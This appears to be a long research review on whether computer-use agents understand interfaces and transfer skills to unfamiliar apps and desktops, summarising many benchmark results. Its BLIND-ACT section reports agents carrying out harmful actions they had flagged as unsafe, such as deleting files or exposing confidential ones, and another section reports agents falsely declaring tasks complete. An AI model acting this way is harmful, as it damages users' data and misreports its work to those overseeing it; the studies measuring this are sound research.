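| With improved training of the predictor | 54.3 | 40.2 |

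Prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 7.4 points that Li and colleagues gained, but only 3.8 of the 12.5 points that Yu and colleagues gained. The rest came from having a model compare the candidates, which doesn't require explicit prediction. The test has about 110 tasks, so 3.8 points is roughly four tasks. Yu and colleagues' full method added between 4.5 and 12.5 points across five agents.

Each group also ran a test on material unlike its training data. Li and colleagues trained their predictor only on Android screens, yet it raised an agent's success on websites from 45.4% to 49.3%. They didn't test scoring without prediction on websites, so the predictions may account for only part of the gain. Yu and colleagues used GUI-Odyssey, a collection of longer phone tasks that span several apps. Their method raised the share of correct steps by 1.0 point for one agent and 0.06 points for another,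 compared with about 1.5 points for each on a collection that matched the training data. The world models that drew screens made both agents worse on GUI-Odyssey. These results fit the graded claim, though two agents are a small sample.

### Practising on predicted screens

A world model can also replace real apps during training, which is useful when the real app handles payments or private messages. *AppDeltaWorld* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next screen as code. The system first searches its records for the kinds of screen that the same action has led to from similar screens in the same app. It then takes the layout of one of these, rewrites it to fit the current situation and fills in the pictures with an image generator. If the records contain no such transition, the system treats the action as invalid or doubtful.

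In a test of 500 predicted screens, AppDeltaWorld had the highest overall score, 73.5 against 72.3 for OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-2. It was better at reproducing the elements and layout of the real screen, scoring 56 and 57 against GPT-Image-2's 44 and 42. But it scored lower on two measures of whether the screen made sense as a result of the action, with 80 and 77 against 92 and 83. A model can therefore score higher overall while being worse at predicting what actions do.

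Xu and colleagues then let an agent practise on the predicted screens and used the sessions that passed their checks, about one in ten, as training data. Training on a mix of these sessions and public data improved an 8-billion-parameter model from 10.2% to 14.1% on MobileGym, a set of simulated apps, and from 9.4% to 14.9% on real Android apps. In a separate comparison, adding the generated sessions to the public data roughly doubled the improvement in the agent's average progress through its tasks. Training on the generated sessions alone made the agent slightly worse.

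Training did not make the agent better at noticing when it had failed. On MobileGym, it wrongly declared a task complete in 36.0% of cases, up from 14.1% before training, and it caused unexpected side effects in 19.7%, up from 5.6%. The generated data may not be the cause, because other agents specialised for interfaces wrongly declared success in 23% to 40% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, did so in 34.0%.

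Xu and colleagues write that the variety of training they can generate "remains bounded by the world model's experience". The benefit of adding generated examples levelled off after about 20,000. If nobody had recorded the keypad app, their system would be of little help there because it would have no earlier screens to look up.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Researchers have long argued about whether a model that predicts well must have a coherent picture of the system it predicts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and the models usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it contained nonexistent flyovers and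 streets with impossible orientations. The models' performance broke down when the researchers forced detours.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a program understands a game. Consider a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A column stays legal until it fills, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

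Vafa and colleagues therefore tested continuations longer than a single step. If two routes end at the same intersection, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations from both. If they end at different intersections, it should find continuations that are legal from only one. A similar test for an agent would have it reach the same list of alarms in two ways, then check whether it expects each button to do the same thing in both cases.

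A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), repeatedly trains an existing model on small sets of data from a known system, such as planets that obey Newton's laws, and checks whether the rules the model picks up match that system. Models tended to group together states that allow the same next moves. An agent with this tendency could treat two screens as equivalent because they have the same buttons, even if an alarm is on in one and off in the other.

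The taxi result now has a different explanation. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside a taxi model trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the model's internal activity whether the taxi was there. The model also used this map. When they altered the activity to "move" the taxi next to its destination, the model's next turn took it there in at least one test for nearly every intersection.

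The model sometimes lost track of its location. Its training rides typically began nine moves from the destination, while the test rides began a median of 32 moves away. When the model was late in a long ride and still far from the destination, its internal signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The model then made an illegal turn that would have been legal at another intersection. This happened in 25.6% of rides with forced detours. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

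Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model located the taxi correctly in every pair, including 94 pairs that failed the test of whether both routes allow the same continuations.

Failure outside the training distribution is therefore weak evidence that a model never learned how the system works. An agent could know what every button does and still go wrong on the sixtieth screen because it has lost track of which alarm it was editing. Teaching it more about buttons wouldn't fix that. The taxi model's accurate map doesn't show that computer-use agents understand the interfaces they use, because its world was much simpler than a phone, with fixed streets and a handful of possible moves.

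### Missing understanding or missing caution?

An agent may also predict an effect correctly and go ahead when it shouldn't. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduces BLIND-ACT, 90 desktop tasks in which a sensible assistant would stop, ask or refuse. Some tasks lead to harmful content, some leave out information the agent needs, and others are contradictory or impossible. One task is to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them.

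On average, the nine models set out to pursue the goal regardless in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesirable action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often (63.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 most often (95.5%). The researchers refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably provoked this behaviour, so 80.8% doesn't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

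Pillai and colleagues attribute the result to models failing to tell which parts of the computer's state matter. Some transcripts don't fit that explanation. In the task about confidential files, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the requested setting was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then typed the command for the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to create a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk, noted that this was unsafe and unrealistic, then tried to do it because the user had asked.

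An experiment with prompts suggests the same thing. Shayegani and colleagues told the agents to consider safety and feasibility, and to pause and reflect before each step. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. *GUI Knowledge Bench* starts from the hypothesis that models lag behind people because they lack knowledge about interfaces. If that were the whole problem here, these instructions shouldn't have helped so much, because they contained no new information about the software.

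Other failures look more like missing understanding, or at least a failure to seek it. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, and the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, and it deleted all the files. The name was a surface cue, like the label on a button. But the agents could have opened the file first, and a person who understands scripts might also carelessly skip that step.

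BLIND-ACT scores what agents set out to do, so its overall rate can't separate a lack of caution from a failure to foresee the result. Asking each agent to predict the result before it acts would help. For example, if a script deletes files, an agent that predicts the deletion and runs the script anyway lacks caution, while one that predicts a tidy folder has misunderstood the script or never looked at it.

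### When the screen changes first

Even a correct prediction can go out of date while the agent is thinking. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested agents on screens that keep changing. In one task, the agent has to click a balloon that drifts across the screen, under three conditions. In Paused, the balloon stays still while the agent thinks. In Replay, the agent sees the balloon move, but a click still counts if it matches the balloon's position in the first screenshot. In Live, the click has to land where the balloon is at that moment.

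When the balloon moved at 8 pixels per second, an agent running on the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every trial in the Paused and Replay conditions and in none in the Live condition. In Live, it chose the right action and met the deadline, but it clicked where the balloon used to be. When the software around the model corrected the click's position just before sending it, success rose from 0% to 100%, although the model responded no faster. The failure therefore doesn't show whether the model understands clicking.

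Starting again with a fresh screenshot can make the agent less accurate. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the agent hit it every time with its original click but missed every time after restarting, because the second round of thinking gave the balloon time to move further. Restarting worked in 99% of trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still.

Correcting the click position isn't enough when the right action changes. In another task, a trading signal reverses after two seconds, so the agent has to make a new decision. Chen and Wang also designed each correction for a particular task. In an unfamiliar app, an agent would have to work out whether a change on the screen affects only where it should click or also what it should do.

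## Does skill in one application carry over to another?

An agent that reliably sets alarms in the dial app may have learned how alarms work, or only how the dial app works. Its success rate there would be the same either way, so to tell which it learned, we can give it the same task in the keypad app.

Most tests of phone agents don't measure whether skill in one app carries over to another, because they pair each task with a single app. On some of these tests, the best agents now complete more than 90% of tasks. That figure could reflect general skill or good knowledge of about 20 apps.

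### One goal in several apps

In September 2026, Tran and colleagues released AnyAppBench, which tests agents on the same tasks in different apps. They took 48 kinds of task from AndroidWorld, wrote 52 more, and sorted all 100 evenly into ten categories, such as messaging, music, maps and clocks. They added 41 apps to the 11 that AndroidWorld uses for these categories. Each task runs in every app in its category, which gives 520 combinations of task and app.

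A separate program checks the result for each combination. One clock app may store its alarms in a database while another only displays them on the screen, so the programs check different places, but they all require an enabled alarm set for the right time. The researchers chose the apps before testing any agent and kept a combination only if a person could complete it with the agents' six actions.

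They tested 13 agents, most of them three times on each combination. In two of these, which the researchers call hybrids, a large commercial model decides what to do and a second model finds the place to tap. The other 11 completed 38.7% of tasks in AndroidWorld's own apps and 27.3% in the new apps, a fall of 11.4 percentage points. These figures give each app equal weight. Some of the results, in percentages, were:

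| Agent | AndroidWorld's tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld's tasks, new apps | Newly written tasks, original apps | Newly written tasks, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1 | 52.1 | 79.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 19.1 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
| Average of all 13 | 46.0 | 32.7 | 45.2 | 31.4 |

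All 13 agents did worse in the new apps on both sets of tasks. The agents that had the highest success rates in the original apps tended to lose the most points, partly because they had more to lose. On AndroidWorld's tasks, Gemini's success rate in the new apps was 64% of its original rate, compared with 86% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 71% for the average agent.

UI Voyager-4B shows why it helps to have both sets of tasks. In the original apps, it completed 53.9% of AndroidWorld's tasks but only 23.2% of the newly written ones. Its developers may have trained it on tasks like AndroidWorld's, and Tran and colleagues say several of the agents had such training. Gemini did about equally well on both sets in the original apps but still lost 20 to 29 points in the new apps, so practice on particular tasks can't explain that drop.

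### What the fall means for the three claims

The results fit the graded claim, that performance falls as conditions move away from the training distribution. They are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that no skill carries over to new apps. If that were true, Gemini should have completed almost none of the tasks in apps that AndroidWorld doesn't use, but it completed more than half.

A defender of the strong claim could reply that these apps were inside Gemini's training distribution, and nobody outside Google can rule that out. Many of the apps are open source, so their code and help pages may well be in the training data of several of the models. But if the distribution is wide enough to include 41 assorted Android apps, the strong claim implies little about the apps people ordinarily use.

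The graded claim predicts that agents will lose less performance in apps that resemble the original, and the calendar apps offer a small test of this. Fossify Calendar is a community project built from the code of Simple Calendar Pro, the original app. On AndroidWorld's tasks, the 13 agents averaged 36.3% in the original and 44.3% in Fossify Calendar, but only 15% to 23% in the other three calendar apps. The messaging apps don't show the same pattern. The agents averaged 71.8% in Fossify Messages, which is also built from the original app's code, and 76.1% in an unrelated app. Shared code is also only a rough measure of how similar two apps are to use.

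### Knowing what to do and knowing where to do it

An agent might fail in a new app because it doesn't know the general steps of the task. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini write a short list of sub-goals from each instruction. Gemini wasn't shown the app, so its list for setting an alarm could include "create a new alarm" and "set the time" but not that the command for a new alarm is in a menu at the top. Five agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters then attempted the tasks with and without these lists.

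In messaging, file management, maps, contacts and clocks, the sub-goals raised success from 37.8% to 40.9%, a gain of 3.2 points before rounding. Success rose by 6.2 points in the original apps and 2.3 in the new ones, so the gap between the two widened from 14.9 to 18.8 points.

This suggests that the agents already knew roughly what to do but had trouble working out where and how to do it in an unfamiliar app. GPT-5.1, which wasn't part of this comparison, failed in a similar way. Asked to create a contact called Jack White and mark him as a favourite, it succeeded in Google Contacts. In an app called Right Contact, it entered the name and number but never saved the contact or marked it as a favourite. The instruction had already told it to mark the contact, so a sub-goal repeating this would have added little.

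The evidence from the sub-goals is weaker than it looks. The measured gap widened by 3.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.4 to +13.1, so the gap may not have really widened at all. In the other five categories (to-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars), the sub-goals lowered success from 18.3% to 14.8%. Success fell more in the original apps (6.3 points) than in the new ones (2.8 points), so the gap narrowed in these categories.

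A plan written without seeing the app can also be wrong for that app. In the keypad app, a list that ends with "save the alarm" would make the agent more likely to stop too early. "Where to do it" also covers two kinds of knowledge. An agent told to switch the alarm on has to find the switch on the screen and know that it appears only after the alarm has been saved. The sub-goals provide neither, so we can't tell from this experiment which one the agents lacked.

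### Why the agents failed

Tran and colleagues used two models, Gemini and a Qwen model, to classify the cause of each failed attempt from its record. The options included a bad plan, a failure to find the right control (grounding), a mix of the two, and a technical fault.

For almost every agent, Gemini attributed most failures to planning, while Qwen attributed most to grounding and technical problems. Their labels matched for only 25.9% of 4,525 failures, barely more than expected by chance. People labelled a partly overlapping sample of 559 failures, attributing 194 to grounding and 151 to planning. Gemini's labels matched theirs 45.1% of the time and Qwen's 36.4%. Only one person labelled each failure, so we don't know how often two people would agree.

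Results for single apps are sometimes more informative than the judges' assessments. In a clock app called Chrono, Gemini-3.1-Pro failed all 30 attempts, while UI-Venus-7B, a far smaller model, succeeded in 18 of 30. Paired with a separate model that found the place to tap, Gemini succeeded in 28. GPT-5.1 went from 0 to 23 with the same help. The two large models could evidently plan tasks in a clock app but had trouble locating or pressing the controls in this one.

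Chrono is an extreme case. It is one of 41 new apps, so even a perfect score there would have raised Gemini's average across them by only about 2.4 points. Across all ten categories, a separate model for finding controls raised Gemini's success in new apps from 52.1% to 61.0% on AndroidWorld's tasks but lowered it from 58.9% to 54.7% on the newly written tasks. Trouble finding controls therefore fully explains some failures but does not explain the overall fall.

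### Unfamiliar apps or harder ones?

The new apps may be harder to use for reasons unrelated to training data. Tran and colleagues used people only to check that each task was possible. They didn't measure how often people failed, or how long they took, in an app they had never opened. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an app is hard for agents because it is unfamiliar or because it is badly designed.

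The differences between apps are large enough to matter. On AndroidWorld's two contact tasks, the agents averaged 84.6% in Google Contacts and 9.0% in an app called Connect You. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The original app sometimes seems harder. On the seven newly written map tasks, the agents averaged 35.2% in OsmAnd, the original app, and more than 40% in each of the two new apps.

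The selection of apps may also have contributed to the 11.4-point fall. The researchers wanted a variety of interfaces and left out nearly identical apps, so their collection probably contains more unusual designs than a typical phone does. The figure is a good estimate of what happened when these agents moved to these apps, but it combines the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty in unknown proportions.

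### Controlling what the agent practises

Researchers can also study transfer by choosing which apps the agent trains on. *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with its AndroidWorld-Generalization benchmark.

They describe phone use as a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. Here the state is the current screen and everything that has happened so far, and the reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The contextual version adds a context, which is chosen before the task begins and doesn't change during it. If the context is a calendar app, the agent will see calendar screens, and its taps will create events and reminders. In a recipe app, a tap in the same place might delete a recipe.

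The researchers divide the contexts into two groups that don't overlap. The agent trains on one group, and its score is its average reward on the other, without further training. Since a context can be defined narrowly or broadly, they made three versions of the test:

| What is new in the test | Example | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The details | Add a contact with a different name and number | 1,149 in 17 apps | 234 in the same apps | 21.8 points |
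| The kind of task | Delete recipes by name, after practice in deleting those with a certain ingredient | 836 in 14 apps | 54 in the same apps | 15.7 points |
| The app | Work in a clock app, after practice in a calendar | 905 in 12 apps | 48 in 5 other apps | 8.3 points |

In all three versions, the training and test tasks have almost the same average difficulty on AndroidWorld's three-level scale.

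The agent was UI-TARS-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. At each training step, it attempted two tasks eight times each. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes actions in successful attempts more likely and actions in failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are all equal, so the agent learns nothing from that task.

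This reward depends on the outcome, so it might get around the argument that training data limits these agents. But the skill learned in 12 apps evidently did not carry over fully to five others, where the benefit shrank from 21.8 points to 8.3. Success in the new apps stopped improving early, while success on the training tasks continued to rise.

### Four more tasks out of 48

The 8.3-point gain amounts to four more successes in 48 tasks, from about nine to 13. If the agent had attempted separate sets of 48 independent tasks before and after training, chance alone would typically have produced a difference of about 8.5 points. It attempted the same 48 tasks both times, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. But the tasks are three variations on each of 16 kinds, so they aren't independent. Eight of the 16 kinds, and so half the tasks, are in one recipe app called Broccoli.

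Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training method, Proximal Policy Optimization, and found gains of 17.1, 15.7 and 8.3 points. The order was the same, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one training run. But they tested both methods on the same five apps, so the repetition can't show whether those apps are typical.

The paper's summary compares the 8.3-point gain with a gain of 26.1 points on new details. The 26.1-point gain comes from a longer training run that began with easy tasks, and the researchers measured it on all 116 AndroidWorld task types. The 21.8-point figure is the fairer comparison because all three versions then have the same amount of training.

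UI-TARS-7B may have seen some of the "new" apps, or others like them, before the experiment began, because it had already trained on a large collection of recorded sessions. The researchers know exactly which apps it practised on during reinforcement learning, but not everything it had encountered before. Their result is therefore about how far the benefit of extra practice spreads, and is weaker evidence of what an agent can do in an app that is missing from all of its training data.

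Their mathematical description assumes the training and test contexts come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the five test apps are further examples of the kind of app the agent trained on, and a larger training set collected in the same way would eventually include apps like them. But the agent trained on only 12 Android apps, a very small sample, so a poor result in the other five could mean either that skills don't transfer well between apps or that 12 apps were too few to learn from.

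### A little practice in the new app

Gu and colleagues also let the agent practise briefly in the new apps. For each of the five, they created eight practice tasks and trained for another 50 steps. Training a separate copy of the model for each app raised the success rate by 10.4 points, from 27.1% to 37.5%, or five more successes out of 48. Training one model on all five apps raised it by 6.3 points, or three more successes.

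Fifty steps of practice in the new apps therefore added about as much as 500 steps in other apps had. This is evidence against any limit that would require a new model for each new app. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that a few examples quickly restored performance on their letter problems.

However, the practice tasks were of the same 16 kinds as the test tasks and differed only in details such as names. The agent may have learned how Broccoli works or only how to do eight particular jobs in it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CoAdapt-GUI*, a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, used different kinds of task for practice and testing. With a different model and 13 new apps, a similar form of training raised success only from 38.6% to 40.0%. In apps from categories missing from the earlier training, such as a finance app when no finance app had been included, it lowered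 success from 29.4% to 25.5%. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from practising the test's own kinds of task. (The same study found larger gains when the agent also kept notes on what it learned.)

Before any practice in the new apps, the follow-up's agent completed 47.2% of tasks in apps from categories covered by the earlier training and 29.4% in apps from other categories. The categories came from Google's app store, so this measure of how unfamiliar each app was didn't depend on whether the agent succeeded. The result supports the graded claim, though some categories may simply be harder.

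### The same app on a different phone

Changing the app changes many things at once. *B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) kept the apps the same and varied the phone's set-up. It used 45 set-ups with different icon positions, icon sizes, wallpapers, languages and devices, and reserved ten of them for testing. The benchmark has 131 everyday tasks, but the researchers trained agents on only six of them, using 210 human demonstrations.

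One type of agent learned to copy these demonstrations from screenshots. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in the set-ups it had trained on, but less than 60% of the time in the new ones. A second type, based on the language model Llama 3, worked from text descriptions of the screen and failed when the phone was in Korean or the device was a tablet. All the training set-ups used the same model of phone, so the tablet was a much larger change than a new wallpaper. Both types did worse in new set-ups even though they were using the same apps they had practised in.

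Training on more varied set-ups helped. On a task that involved finding a page in the language settings, the success rate rose from 23% with seven training set-ups to 53% with all 35.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o, which had no training on these tasks, while changing one feature at a time. Moving the icons hurt its performance most, and switching the phone to French had little effect. When the icons moved, some apps were no longer on the home screen, and the model had to look for them elsewhere. In one case, it couldn't see Wikipedia and tapped the icon for Walmart instead. The change had made the task longer as well as less familiar, and GPT-4o worked from a text description of the screen, so the result doesn't necessarily show that the model relied on where icons usually are.

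Demonstrations could also mislead GPT-4o. When the researchers put three examples in its instructions, its success rate rose from 33% to 67% at setting an alarm for every weekday, but fell from 30% to 20% on a task in the Wikipedia app. The model often copied the action that had completed the task in an example, whatever step it had reached itself. The tick in the keypad app could lead an agent to make the same mistake. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old models now, so these results are more useful for showing how agents fail than for estimating how often current ones do.

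### What a decisive experiment would need

The three designs have different weaknesses:

| Study | What changes | What the researchers know about earlier training | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | The app, with the goal fixed | Very little | The new apps may be harder |
| Gu and colleagues | The app and the tasks | Everything practised in reinforcement learning | Five test apps, and half the tests in one of them |
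| Lee and colleagues | Layout, language and device | The demonstrations, but not the pretraining | Some changes add extra steps |

Training two copies of the same model on different apps and testing each copy on both could separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. Suppose one copy trains on the dial app, then succeeds 80% of the time there and 50% of the time in the keypad app, a fall of 30 points. The other copy trains on the keypad app, then succeeds 75% of the time there and 65% of the time in the dial app. Comparing the two copies within each app shows that familiarity adds 15 points in the dial app and 25 in the keypad app, an average of 20. The other 10 points of the first copy's fall are due to the keypad app being harder.

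Neither copy should have seen the test apps before the experiment. The surest way to guarantee this is to write new apps after the model's pretraining has ended. The experiment would need dozens of them, because with only five, a single awkward app can determine the result. The practice and test tasks should differ in kind, and the researchers should decide how different each test app is from the training apps before any agent tries it. People who have never used the apps should attempt the same tasks.

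The agents should also predict what each control will do before they press it. This would help distinguish an agent that predicts correctly but taps the wrong place from one that misunderstands the control, for example by expecting the tick to switch the alarm on. Tran and colleagues' judges had to guess at this difference from records of failed attempts, which is probably one reason they disagreed so often.

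Newly written apps would still mostly follow familiar conventions, so an agent that did well in them would show only that its skills carry over to new apps of a familiar kind. Testing the strong claim properly would require apps that break those conventions, where an agent has to learn what the controls do by using them.

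## Does more varied training remove the limit?

If an agent trained in 12 apps does poorly in five others, the obvious remedy is to train it in many more. There are two reasons to expect this to work, and they lead to different predictions.

The coverage view is that an agent trained on enough software will seldom meet anything unfamiliar, because almost every new app will resemble one in its training data. The structure view is that varied training changes what the agent learns. No habit tied to one app's appearance works in every app, so the agent learns general facts about software, such as that a change may need saving and that a missing command is probably in a menu.

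Both views predict that more varied training will bring more success in ordinary apps, so only tests in unusual apps can show which view is right. Suppose developers train an agent on a thousand clock apps, and OK saves the alarm in every one. In the altered dial app, where OK discards the alarm, the coverage view predicts that this agent will do no better than one trained on ten apps, and may do worse because its habit of pressing OK is stronger. On the structure view, the agent will probably still press OK first, but it will then check the list, see that the alarm is missing and try the other button.

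Both views could be partly right, in which case we need to know how fast success in unusual interfaces rises as training becomes more varied, compared with success in ordinary ones.

### Early results inside and outside the training data

When Anthropic released its first model for computer use in October 2024, it reported that the model had generalised quickly from training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. This fits the structure view, since a calculator looks nothing like an online shop. But the model had already been trained on a huge amount of text and images, some of it about software. The training on simple programs may mainly have taught it to turn what it had already learned into clicks.

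In the same year, Wei Li and colleagues published *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*. They fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of recorded phone use, then tested them on tasks from inside and outside the domain of the training data. On tasks inside the domain, success rose fast enough that collecting more recordings looked like a feasible route to a reliable agent. Success rose much more slowly on tasks outside it, and they concluded that more fine-tuning data might not be enough, especially when the instruction gave only a general goal. The slower rise is evidence against a pure structure view, but any rise outside the domain is hard to explain on a pure coverage view.

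Results on transfer between operating systems are similarly mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, cites an experiment in which models trained on two operating systems did better on one of them than models trained on that system alone, so something they learned on the other system must have helped. But models trained on only one system did worse on the other than models that had been trained on that other system.

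### What a large collection contains

*ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest public efforts to widen the training data. Its data comes from Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, iOS and the web. It includes 471,000 exercises in understanding screens, about 19,000 recorded sessions averaging nine steps, and 17.1 million examples of finding something on a screen, or about 900 for every session.

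The researchers first had commercial models explore the software, but the models kept doing similar things. A simple program that chose its actions at random reached a much wider range of screens. It produced more than 15,000 of the 19,000 sessions in the collection. These sessions often have no clear goal, but they can still teach a model what controls do, because each step records a screen, an action and the screen that followed. In some of the understanding exercises, the model also has to describe what changed between two screens or infer what an element is for.

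Liu and colleagues used this material to train several versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL. They report that success on a set of website tasks rose by 26.6 percentage points, to 47.4%, and that scores on a test of finding controls in professional software rose by 10.7 points. These gains are large, but both views predict them because the collection covers both websites and desktop programs.

Liu and colleagues also point out that recorded sessions go out of date as software changes. If the coverage view is right, developers can never finish collecting data, because every redesign may create screens that no recording resembles. Knowledge of how software generally works would go out of date more slowly.

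### Rare apps and unfamiliar desktops

OSWorld's desktop tasks run only on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, with the GNOME desktop. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 305 new, more varied tasks. In 117 of them, the agent has to use apps that such tests rarely include, like Archive Manager. Another 79 run on less common versions of Linux or with other desktops, which can arrange windows and menus differently. The remaining 109 require at least four apps each.

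Each task is a chain of about nine subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after completing the earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged from the screenshots which subgoals an agent had completed. Its verdicts matched a person's for 94.1% of subgoals, almost as often as two people's verdicts matched (95.6%). An agent's score is the percentage of tasks in which it completed every subgoal that people considered feasible:

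| Model | Rare apps | Unfamiliar desktops | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.1 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.1 | 60.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 66.7 | 32.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 32.5 | 1.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43.6 | 12.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20.5 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 40.2 | 10.1 | 28.9 |

Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on the new tasks. Unfamiliar software may be one reason for the gap, but the new tasks are also longer and involve 3.45 apps on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld.

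The difference is much larger for MiniMax M3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). It completed 75.2% of OSWorld's tasks but only 8 of the 79 tasks (10%) on unfamiliar desktops. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers include few such desktops in their training data because there is little money in supporting them. This is the coverage view, and it fits the open-weight models well, since all of them did worse on unfamiliar desktops than with rare apps.

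It doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Sol, which did about equally well on both groups of tasks. OpenAI may have trained it on unusual desktops, or the model may have learned something about desktops in general, and outsiders can't tell which. Opus 5's 6.5-point deficit could be due to chance, since one task is worth 1.3 points in the smaller group.

The Qwen models come closest to testing the effect of better training, because each newer model is about the same size as an older one. Between Qwen 3.6 and Qwen 3.8, the 27-billion-parameter model gained 23 points with rare apps and 13 on unfamiliar desktops. The larger Qwen 3.8 model scored 34 and 32 points higher, respectively, than its Qwen 3.6 counterpart. Success on unfamiliar desktops rose along with success elsewhere, but the gap did not close. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, may simply have added more kinds of desktop to the training data, and the two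 larger models may also differ in design.

Training can also improve one skill without changing the others much. Steps in which the model dragged or moved the pointer made progress 41.0% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 74.3% for Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic had trained specifically for these actions. But both models completed 68.4% of tasks on unfamiliar desktops.

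MiniMax M3's failures were often basic. Only 39.0% of its clicks made progress, compared with 89.0% for Opus 5. Once, it tried to close a window but missed the cross in the corner. It had evidently identified the cross as the close button, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the mistake.

Some subgoals were impossible, for instance because a menu didn't contain the option the task required. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on such a subgoal, Sonnet 5 spent 39.8 and MiniMax M3 spent 80.7. An agent with a good idea of how menus are organised should be able to conclude that an option isn't there. But giving up early isn't always wise, because the option may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened.

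OSWorld-Pro doesn't include the same tasks on an ordinary Ubuntu desktop, so its scores don't separate the effect of an unfamiliar desktop from the difficulty of the tasks. The comparisons between phone apps have much the same problem. OSWorld-Pro also doesn't test the kind of unfamiliarity that matters most here, which is controls that do something different from usual. Its desktops may hide the menus or put the close button on the other side, but the button still closes the window.

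### How much of OSWorld is about interfaces?

Scores on the original OSWorld have risen from below 10% in 2024 to about 90%. In August, the best system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) completed 90.2% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% without an accessibility tree or a special channel for running code. College students in the original study completed about 72%.

Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks to find out what these scores mean. Most tasks take fewer than ten actions, and a typical one is to fill the background of an image with green. About 15% need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with a short program. One task, for example, is to fill each blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above it. Someone who can't program would do this by hand, but a model can write a few lines of Python and hardly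 use the spreadsheet program.

Almost half of OSWorld's tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent can handle an interface. This hardly affects the agent's usefulness, since the user gets the spreadsheet whether the agent uses the interface or writes code, but it matters a great deal for the question of limits. An agent that avoids an unfamiliar interface by writing code isn't limited by its lack of experience with that interface, but its success is no evidence that it understands the controls.

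Newer agents seem to rely heavily on code. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a later and much harder set of tasks, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct connections to programs. It did well where the data had a clear structure, and less well where a requirement appeared only on the screen. *RecreationWorld* (2026) compares two models that had to rebuild TeXworks, an editor for scientific documents, while examining the original. Claude Opus 4.8 made 111 calls to its desktop tools and 83 to Bash, a command line, while Opus 5 made 19 desktop calls and 221 Bash calls. Opus 5 still used the program's controls, but it automated the work. In 88 of its Bash calls, it ran commands that operated the interface, moved windows or captured the screen. This was a single pair of runs, so it can't show that all newer models work this way.

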